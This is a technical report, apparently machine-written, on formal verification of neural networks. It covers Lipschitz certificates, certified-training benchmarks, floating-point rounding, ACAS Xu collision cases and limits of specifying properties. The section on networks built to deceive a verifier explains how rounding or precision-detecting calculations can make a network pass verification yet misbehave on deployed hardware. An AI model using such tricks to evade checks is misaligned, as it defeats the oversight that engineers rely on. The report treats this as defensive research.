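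The approach that suits local training best limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer $k$ has constant $L_k$, then the whole network can stretch distances by at most

$$L = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so in an ordinary network only the weights can. Wong and Kolter cite Parseval networks as an early design that limits how much each layer can increase distances.

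The constant gives a robustness guarantee almost for free. Suppose the top class leads every other class by at least $m$. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance $d$, the list of scores moves by at most $Ld$. The lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and another score rises by the same amount, which is $Ld/\sqrt{2}$ each. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$, and the prediction can't change within a distance of

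$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For a ten-layer network with a lead of 0.5, this distance is 0.35 if every layer's constant is 1. If every constant is 1.5, the product is about 58 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.006. The product can also overstate the true stretching. If one layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, but the product of their constants is 4. Keeping every constant at 1 or below during training stops the product from growing with each layer, but it rules out some networks.

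Each layer can satisfy a limit of this kind without information from any other layer, and the separate limits combine into a guarantee about the whole network. The limit on distance in the earlier example, which held through all eight rotations, works the same way. The guarantee holds whatever algorithm set the weights, provided the software computes the constants correctly.

An engineer could therefore train a layer with Forward-Forward and, after every update, divide its weights by their stretching factor whenever that factor exceeds 1. Hinton's design divides activation vectors by their length, which can stretch distances between short vectors by an unlimited factor, so the design would need changes. Limiting the weights would also limit how far training could raise the goodness, so the threshold would have to be low enough to reach.

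The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. A change of 2/255 in every value of a small colour image has a Euclidean length of 0.43, so proving robustness with $L = 1$ would require a lead of at least 0.61. A constant based on the largest change to any single value suits this case better. For one layer, this constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W$, which is also the largest factor by which an interval radius can grow. In the rotation example, the absolute weights in each row add up to 1.41, the factor by which the boxes grew at every layer. The guaranteed distance for this measure is $m/(2L)$, because both scores can move by $L$ times the change in the input.

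The strongest published result of this type comes from SortNet, a specialised architecture without ReLUs whose Lipschitz constant is 1. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation distance of 8/255, Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 40.4 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for their own method. At 2/255, SortNet is behind, with 56.9 percent to their method's 65.1 percent. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at the larger distance.

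### Guarantees that hold for any weights

Some designs guarantee a property whatever values the weights take. The simplest example is a ReLU at the output, which ensures the output is never negative. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) describes a more useful design for tasks where only one class needs protection, such as spam filtering, where the filter must still recognise spam that its sender has disguised.

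The classifier first computes features $\varphi(x)$ with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, then passes them to a function $g$ that is convex for any weights. A positive score means the protected class. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so if the gradient of $g$ at the current features has length $G$, an input change of size $d$ can lower the score by at most $GLd$. The score therefore stays positive within a distance of

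$$\frac{g(\varphi(x))}{G\,L}$$

A score of 2, a gradient of 4 and a constant of 1 give a distance of 0.5. The calculation takes milliseconds and doesn't split any ReLUs. But the tangent gives only a lower limit on the score, so the guarantee covers only one class.

Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, apply the same principle to a different property. Their layer models a fixed amount $M$ of a resource that several consumers share. If $f$ is the amount left free, $x_j$ is how much of consumer $j$ is present and $\sigma_j(f)$ is how much each unit of it takes up, then

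$$M = f + \sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j(f)$$

Uptake rises with $f$, so adding more of one consumer must lower $f$, because otherwise the right side would exceed $M$. This holds at every step of training, whatever the learned parameters are, as long as uptake is positive and increases with $f$. In the main application, RNA target sites compete for a limited supply of a gene-silencing protein complex.

Neither guarantee depends on how training sets the weights, so both would still hold under local training. But the engineer has to know the required property before designing the network, and nobody knows how to build in a property like "recognises runways".

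### Accuracy in 2026 and what it costs

The best ReLU networks in the 2026 papers learn partly from an adversarially trained teacher. In Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, the student sees an adversarial example and learns to match the teacher's class probabilities for the original image. De Palma's CC-Dist matches the teacher's last hidden layer instead. Both also train on interval bounds. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent:

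| Method | Reported by | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| Interval bounds, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
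| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

About a third of images have no guarantee even at 2/255, a change that most people would not notice. AD-CERT's students also had much lower ordinary accuracy than their teachers, by 9.5 percentage points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255.

Certified training also doesn't necessarily make a network harder to fool. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, the student kept 68.4 percent accuracy at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.4 percent. De Bartolomeis and colleagues saw the same pattern with older methods. On CIFAR-10, the best certified networks had an error rate under attack up to 15 points higher than adversarially trained ones, though certified training did better on MNIST with limits on each pixel. They suggest that unstable ReLUs cause the gap, which widened in their experiments when the allowed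 change grew or the classes lay closer together. Both factors affect the number of unstable ReLUs.

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's student network had 36.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8 percent certified accuracy. A better verifier could therefore raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and any larger improvement would have to come from a more robust network.

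### Problems with the comparisons

Certified training always trades off ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one setting for each method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look better just because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance. They automatically searched the settings of four methods and compared the full range of trade-offs each could achieve.

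Older methods outperformed their published results. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 over the best earlier figures. At 8/255, all four methods performed about equally well, and plain interval training was among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered most. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this distance has stalled.

They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which overstates how well a network will do on new ones. They followed it themselves to compare their results with earlier work, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate images. The networks chosen with the separate images almost always had worse trade-offs on the test set, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high.

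Small differences in the table are not reliable evidence that one method is better. Repeated training runs varied by up to about 0.5 points, so Kaulen and colleagues count only larger differences as significant. AD-CERT's average lead over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet was 0.37 points, which is below that threshold. Results differed by more when Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8 percent, nearly 5 points below De Palma's result.

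A comparison of local training with backpropagation would face the same problems. A locally trained network might have higher certified accuracy only because its settings reduced ordinary accuracy more. A fair test would tune both methods equally on separate images and compare them at several levels of ordinary accuracy.

### Could a certified objective be layer-local?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a certified training method that is also layer-local. Interval training and COLT both send an error back from the output, so neither is layer-local.

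Much of the calculation is already local, though. A layer's interval bounds depend only on its own weights and the box from the previous layer, so the layer's stability penalty can be computed, and its weights adjusted to reduce that penalty, without information from later layers. A limit on the layer's Lipschitz constant can be applied locally too.

One possible design would give each layer its own small classifier, as Mono-Forward does. Each layer would receive a box of possible activations instead of a single set, and would train on its classifier's worst-case loss over that box. No gradient would pass to the previous layer. Each layer would learn to make its classifier's predictions provable, which is closer to a contract than a low average loss over examples is.

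But proofs about the next layer require tight bounds on the activations, not on the classifier's scores. If the layer in the first example of this section had another unit, $c = \max(0, 100x)$, to which its classifier gave zero weight, the worst-case loss would stay the same, so training would do nothing to shrink $c$. The next layer would then receive a value anywhere from 70 to 130. A penalty on the width of every range would fix this case, but it would also shrink features that only later layers use, which would worsen the usual weakness of local training.

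COLT would be a natural starting point for an experiment. Adding a classifier after each layer and stopping the gradient there would make COLT's training layer-local from the first stage. Comparing this version with ordinary COLT on the same network would show how much certified accuracy depends on gradients from later layers.

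## Does a proof still hold on the machine that runs the network?

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round the result of most operations. The main machine-learning libraries default to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. A property proved for the exact function can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs.

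The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is $2^{24}$. Just above that it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule rounds it back down. The order of additions then changes the answer:

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

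Suppose a classifier's first score is $16{,}777{,}216 + 1 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$ and its second score is 1. In exact arithmetic the first class wins by 2 to 1, and a verifier would certify it. A program that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0 for the first score and predicts the second class. A certificate is safe from rounding only if the proved lead is larger than the largest error rounding can cause.

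### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Ordinary networks seldom combine such large and small numbers, but an attacker can build one that does. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding errors, and a complete verifier wrongly reported them as robust (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021). A complete verifier's answers are exact only if both it and the network compute without rounding.

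A hidden behaviour can also depend on the machine instead of the input. Slides from the tyre maker Continental (2026) describe a small calculation that detects precision: $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Another detects the order of additions, which can differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics card. A network containing such a detector could behave well on the verifier's computer and badly on the one it is deployed on.

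Some verifiers guard against rounding error in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this isn't enough if the machine adds the numbers in a different order. The slides give an example in 64-bit arithmetic with the numbers $2^{53}$, 1 and 1. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets a range containing only $2^{53} + 2$. A machine that adds them to $2^{53}$ one at a time gets $2^{53}$, which is outside that range. A sound verifier must either use the machine's order or allow for every possible order. Continental has announced a verifier designed to allow for every order.

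The order is hard to find out. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX, the standard file format for giving networks to verifiers, doesn't record it. Parallel hardware can change the order between runs, and some software chooses its convolution algorithm based on the workload. Some programs also merge layers to save time. If a verifier merges batch normalisation into the next convolution but the deployed program doesn't, the program rounds differently from the network in the proof.

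### Errors in the verifier itself

A Lipschitz guarantee needs little calculation, but the software still has to compute the constants correctly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a program by Leino and colleagues.

The first was in the estimate of each layer's constant. The program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the weights and divided it by its length, adding a billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, that addition made the estimate too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This barely changes the network's outputs, but the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. They found adversarial examples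 within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The second flaw made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every distance, even though the smallest change can alter the class when scores are tied. The third flaw was a rounding error that turned the constants of networks with tiny weights into zero, so the program certified everything.

Fixing these bugs would not have made the program sound, because its method approaches the true constant from below. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two values and leaves the second unchanged, so its constant is 2. Starting from the vector $(1, 1)$, the method's first three estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997. Each is too low, so each would make the guaranteed distance too large.

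Tobler and colleagues use a method that approaches from above. Starting with the weight matrix $A_0 = W$, it computes

$$A_{k+1} = A_k^T A_k, \qquad \|W\| \le \|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}$$

where $\|W\|$ is the layer's constant and $\|A_k\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same layer the bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001, and stopping early is always safe.

They wrote the new program in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On three networks, the share of test images it certified was 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points lower than with the flawed program. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. But the proof about the program assumes that the neural network itself computes without rounding.

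### Making room for rounding

That assumption can fail. Using the same three networks, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found pairs of inputs that the 32-bit networks classified differently even though the verified program had certified one of them. The certified distances were only between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search of ordinary images at the usual distances found no false certificates.

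Murray then changed the weights to make rounding errors larger. The changed MNIST network adds 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect from the output scores. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz constants unchanged. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers leave few digits for the small activations that determine the class. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. In the CIFAR-10 version, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent, were false.

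A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Two inputs can be extremely close and still fall on opposite sides of a rounding step, which moves their outputs apart by a fixed amount. Murray's remedy is to keep the exact network's constant and add a separate allowance for rounding:

$$\hat{m}(x) > L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{m}(x)$ is the lead that the deployed network computes, and $L$ bounds how fast the exact lead can change. $E_0$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

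These allowances build up one layer at a time. If $D_k$ bounds the error in the activations after layer $k$, then

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is slightly larger than the layer's Lipschitz constant and $\beta_k$ is the new rounding error. This works like a contract, because a limit on the error entering a layer gives a limit on the error leaving it. If each of ten layers adds an error of at most $10^{-6}$, the total is at most $10^{-5}$ when every $\alpha_k$ is 1, and about $10^{-4}$ when every $\alpha_k$ is 1.5. Limiting how much each layer stretches distances, which local training could do, therefore also limits rounding errors.

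Forward-Forward training could make $\beta_k$ larger, because new rounding errors grow with the activations and training raises the goodness of correctly labelled inputs. Hinton divides each layer's activation vector by its length, which would keep the next layer's inputs small, but Murray's theory doesn't cover that operation.

The cost of the allowance depends heavily on the task. With 32-bit arithmetic, Murray's certified accuracies in percent were:

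| Test set | Euclidean distance | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measured activations to tighten the allowance. The networks for CIFAR-10 and the 62 character classes have the same hidden layers, so the size of those layers doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, and their Euclidean length is about 207 times the certified distance, compared with 35 times for the characters, so rounding errors take up more of the lead.

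The allowance did not eliminate any certificates with 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also found a much faster way to compute the constants, which took 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. The proofs of the theory are computer-checked, but the Python program that applies it is not formally verified.

### Which verifiers account for rounding?

α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic in the network and in its own calculations. According to Murray, so do NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum. PyRAT rounds its own bounds outward. ERAN, an older collection of tools, also allows for rounding in the network, as does FMIPVerify, which researchers have tested only on much smaller networks.

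This protection can greatly reduce certified accuracy. When ERAN ignored rounding, its certified accuracy on Murray's CIFAR-10 network was 41.26 percent, higher than that of Murray's own method. Counting the 32-bit rounding errors reduced it to 3.00 percent, even though Murray's test left some of them out. ERAN adds an error for every multiplication in its analysis, and these errors compound through the width and depth of the network.

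Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and left the rest unsolved.

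Some of the simplest properties are false in 32-bit arithmetic. The SoftSign function, $x/(1 + |x|)$, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but the program returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input of 15.0000029. Adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator. For functions of one number, Manino and colleagues could check such properties by trying every 32-bit input, about 4.3 billion in all. Of the 58 properties they tested for standard mathematical functions, only 42 held.

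The software verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Layer-by-layer contracts might help, because a tool that can check one layer's code could check a network in pieces. But the tools would first have to become more reliable on single layers.

### Low-bit networks

Networks that use whole numbers avoid many of these problems. Quantisation converts a network to low-precision numbers, usually 8-bit integers, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. An 8-bit integer lies between −128 and 127, so the product of two is at most 16,384 in size. A unit connected to all 3,072 values of a small colour image adds 3,072 of these products, which total at most about 50 million in size. A 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion, so the sum is exact regardless of the order in which the products are added.

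The program still has to rescale and round these sums before the next layer, but it can use a fixed rule that a verifier can model exactly. Existing methods use either integer programming or SMT solvers that work on individual bits. For some networks whose weights and activations have only two possible values, the question can be written in pure logic and answered by a SAT solver.

Manino and colleagues mention indications that verifying a network down to the last bit may be fundamentally harder than verifying it with exact real numbers.

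A quantised network also needs its own proof. Suppose the first class leads the second by $0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2$, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest quarter. The weights become 0.5 and −0.5, so at the input $(1, 1)$ the lead falls from 0.1 to 0 and the classes tie. A proof for the German Aerospace Center's 2-bit Forward-Forward network would therefore need to cover its 2-bit form. Exact integer methods would apply if its activations are also integers.

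### Analog hardware

The analog chips Hinton had in mind for Forward-Forward would represent activations as voltages and weights as conductances, which measure how easily current flows. Multiplying a voltage by a conductance gives a current, and currents add up when they meet in a wire. Computing this way could use far less energy than digital arithmetic.

Analog components vary, so two chips built to the same design can compute different functions. Forward-Forward, unlike backpropagation, needs no model of either chip, so each chip could learn weights that suit its own quirks. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because the weights are useful only on the chip that learned them and are lost when it fails.

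Forward-Forward can train a network without knowing what function the chip computes, but formal verification requires knowing either that function or reliable limits on how far it can differ from a known one.

Such limits can be enough if they are tight. In the earlier example of certified training, one network's lead was $3x - 2x$ and the other's was $x$, so both lead by 1 at $x = 1$. If each weight can be off by up to 10 percent, the first lead can fall to $2.7 - 2.2 = 0.5$, while the second can fall only to 0.9. At 20 percent, the first lead can disappear, but the second is still at least 0.8. A proof that allows for a 20 percent error is therefore possible only for the second network, and it would cover every chip within that tolerance.

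Analog errors could be much larger than rounding errors. If each layer's activations have length 10 and the hardware can be off by 1 percent of that length, each layer adds an error of up to 0.1. After ten layers that don't stretch distances, the total error could reach 1, which is 100,000 times the rounding error in the ten-layer example above. Engineers would also have to show that the 1 percent tolerance holds as the chip ages and its temperature changes. Measurements on a sample of chips can support that tolerance but can't prove it for every chip.

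A detailed model of the chip would make the proof easier, but it could also remove the reason for using Forward-Forward. Hinton notes that backpropagation can train through an unknown component if engineers first learn a differentiable model of it. A model accurate enough to give tight proofs would often be accurate enough for backpropagation too. The conflict is only partial, because a verifier can use limits on a component's output without knowing its slope, which backpropagation needs.

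Engineers could also train a digital network to imitate the chip and then verify it, but a proof about the digital network wouldn't cover the chip because the imitation is only approximate. Hinton proposes this kind of imitation, called distillation, for transferring what one chip has learned to another.

Randomised smoothing needs no model of the chip, so it could give an analog classifier a statistical guarantee, as long as the chip's behaviour doesn't drift between runs.

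## What can be specified, and what does a proof leave out?

Even a proof that accounts for every rounding error guarantees only the property that someone wrote down, so a network can satisfy every written property and still cause an accident. Engineers can write useful properties for a network whose inputs are speeds and distances, but this is much harder when the inputs are photographs or text.

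### Requirements for a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu networks are a favourable case for specification because their inputs are physical quantities. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which requires no action. The full system has 45 networks and switches between them according to its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

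*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) quotes a property from the original work on the system: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network commands a turn. To specify this, engineers give each input a range, so that "directly ahead" becomes a range of angles close to zero, and require that "clear of conflict" not get the best score. The 2025 competition showed that verifiers now handle such properties easily.

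This is an open-loop property, meaning it concerns a single run of one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input.

Braking shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a network must signal "brake" whenever an obstacle is within 50 metres, and a verifier proves that it always does. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs

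$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The car hits the obstacle even though the network met its specification and the proof was correct.

### Unsafe encounters in the closed loop

Bak and Tran tried to prove that ACAS Xu's early prototype networks prevent collisions. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and checked for this once per second.

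The researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on each one without analysing the layers. They divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backward from each. For every group, they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

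The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. The researchers replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix that case, so the fault may lie in a limit the designers set outside the networks.

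A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's relative angle jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

The method proved the system safe when the aircraft's own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, the researchers found a case in which the original networks failed to prevent a collision.

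Random simulation would have missed most of this. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most sets of 1.5 million simulations produced none.

These results don't show that the system makes flying more dangerous overall. Its designers judge it by how much it lowers the rate of near-collisions compared with having no system, and it can do well on that measure while causing some collisions.

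### Contracts with the rest of the system

In the braking example, engineers could have started from the requirement that the car stop before the obstacle. If the car can travel at up to 30 metres per second, the network has to signal from at least 75 metres away. This gives a contract between the network and the rest of the car.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply the idea to a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. They divide the requirement in two:

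$$\text{light is red} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{network reports red} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{car stops within 3 seconds}$$

Engineers can model the right-hand step, which covers the brakes and the car's motion, with established methods. The left-hand step is the network's, and no formula defines which images show a red light. In place of a formula, Păsăreanu and colleagues use a list of regions. They group training images that are close together and share a label, then try to prove that the network gives that label to every image in the region around each group.

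They tested this on ACAS Xu, using 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advisories. They proved that the network gives no wrong advisory in 125 regions and that it avoids particular wrong advisories in another 52. When an input falls outside the proved regions, a guard has to detect that the contract doesn't apply and trigger a safe action. This may be practical for a network with five input variables. With camera images, few new inputs would fall inside a proved region, so the guard might stop the car at almost every junction.

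A guard can also watch the car's behaviour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairing a learned controller with a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger. The proof then covers the backup controller and the rule for switching to it, so the learned controller doesn't have to be small enough to verify. But the monitor also relies on sensors. If it gets its information from the same camera network and that network misses a pedestrian, the monitor won't trigger the switch. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the scene description that later components use, and want each component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

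For the closed loop itself, much recent work looks for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. Suppose $x_t$ is a robot's distance in metres from the centre of its lane after $t$ seconds, and its steering network ensures that

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.4$$

If the robot is within 1 metre of the centre now, it will be within 0.9 metres a second later. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore a certificate that the robot will be within a metre of the centre at every one-second check, however long it runs. The verifier only has to prove the claim about a single step. For more complicated systems, a second neural network can learn the certificate and a verifier can check it.

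The limit of 0.4 still needs justification. If the robot finds its lane with a camera, that justification depends partly on how accurately a network interprets the images.

### Robustness as a substitute for correctness

No formula defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. People vary in size, posture and clothing, and an image may show only an arm sticking out from behind a parked van. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it instead of training a network.

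Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the network give the same answer for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of a photograph that a person has labelled. This requirement is precise, but much weaker than recognising pedestrians.

A network's answer can be robust and still wrong. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in a dark coat for a lamp post, a verifier may still be able to prove that the answer stays the same for every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require the answer to be the correct class, which exposes the mistake in a labelled photograph, but the images a network sees on the road have no labels.

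The distance also excludes many ordinary changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it can change a pixel at the edge of a white stripe on black tarmac by 255 steps. The networks described earlier are certified for changes of up to 2 steps at the smaller of the two standard distances.

The proof also doesn't cover inputs that resemble none of the examples. If each value in a small colour image can change by at most 2 steps, it can take at most five of 256 levels. Even if a verifier proved robustness around 10,000 test images, the proofs would cover fewer than one in $10^{5246}$ of all possible images. This exaggerates the gap, because most possible images are meaningless noise, but a new photograph of a street will almost never be within 2 steps of an old one at every pixel.

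Training the network layer by layer doesn't supply the missing definition. Each layer learns from the same labelled photographs, and a proof that the layer's goodness stays high near those photographs would leave out the same things.

### Properties that cover every input

A global specification applies to all inputs, so it doesn't depend on a choice of examples. For a network that sets braking force from distance and speed, an engineer can require that the force never falls as the obstacle gets closer, at any speed. In the small network at the start of the report, the first score was never lower than the second, which is also a global property.

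If a classifier uses at least two classes and its inputs vary continuously, it cannot give the same answer to every pair of nearby inputs, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. Global robustness therefore needs a modified definition, such as one that lets the classifier refuse to answer on some inputs. If its scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, it can decline whenever the top class leads by less than $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. Any two inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ that both get an answer then get the same answer.

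This holds for images nobody has collected, including foggy ones. But the classifier can still misclassify all of them with high confidence, or give no answer so often that it is useless.

Engineers can also state requirements in terms of objects. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects and their positions rather than pixels. A simulator can link positions to pixels by generating an image for every position of a runway, and a verifier can then check whether the network finds the runway in every image. The resulting guarantee covers only the simulator's images, so validation has to establish whether they resemble what the aircraft's camera will capture.

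### What researchers have proved about transformers

Proofs about language models mostly concern small models and narrow properties. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the field as "at a very early stage". It tests ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including the compact language model TinyBERT, on 140 problems each.

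The specification is local robustness again. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and the verifier allows the numbers for selected words to change by up to $\varepsilon$. A proof covers replacing a selected word with a synonym if the synonym's numbers are within $\varepsilon$ of the original word's, but it doesn't cover inserting a new word such as "not".

Much of the difficulty comes from the products of activations inside a transformer. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most $q$ and also at most $k$. The method in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* always uses the same one of these two bounds. If that is $q$, then at $q = 1$ and $k = 0$ the bound is 1, while the true product is 0. Liu and colleagues use both by writing the smaller one with a ReLU:

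$$\min(q, k) = q - \max(0,\; q - k)$$

Verifiers already have good ways to bound a ReLU, so they can adjust the bounding lines to suit each problem. This made the bounds more precise on most of the tasks but took more time.

Other researchers prove claims about parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies properties of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens. One kind of certificate shows that the same tokens still get the most attention when the input changes slightly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a small extracted circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on a stated set of inputs. It expressly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models.

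*BlockCert* (2025) studies a larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces blocks of the model with extracted versions and bounds how far the result can differ from the original. It uses Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, to verify its central theorem, which combines the blocks' errors. But those errors are measured on particular prompts, and how much each block can amplify differences in its input is partly assumed. The paper therefore claims no guarantee for all inputs.

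### Why "harmless" has no formal statement

Developers want a chatbot to be harmless, but there is no agreed way to write that as a condition on its output. Faster verifiers would not remove this more basic obstacle to verifying language models.

Some conditions on text are easy to guarantee. A program can stop a model from printing a certain word by removing it from the permitted outputs, without any proof about the network. But the model can convey the same meaning in other words. Harm also depends on facts outside the text. The same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, and a genuine photograph can mislead with a false caption.

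One could define harm by its effects, for example by requiring that an answer raise the probability of injury by no more than one in a million compared with no answer. That would require a model of what readers would do with the answer, as well as agreement on which outcomes count as harm and how much risk is acceptable. People disagree about both of these questions.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for agents built on language models. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and not disturb them during rest periods. One layer checks the plan against the carer's intent and the rules, another checks whether the robot is allowed to act in the current surroundings, and a third controls its movements. If each layer's contract holds with probability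 at least 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97.

Bensalem and colleagues stress that such guarantees are bounds on probabilities, not proofs of correct behaviour. Someone has to estimate the 0.99 from records of past runs, which are not independent samples. They list this estimation as an open problem, along with turning informal intentions into conditions that a program can check.

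### Proofs based on understanding a network

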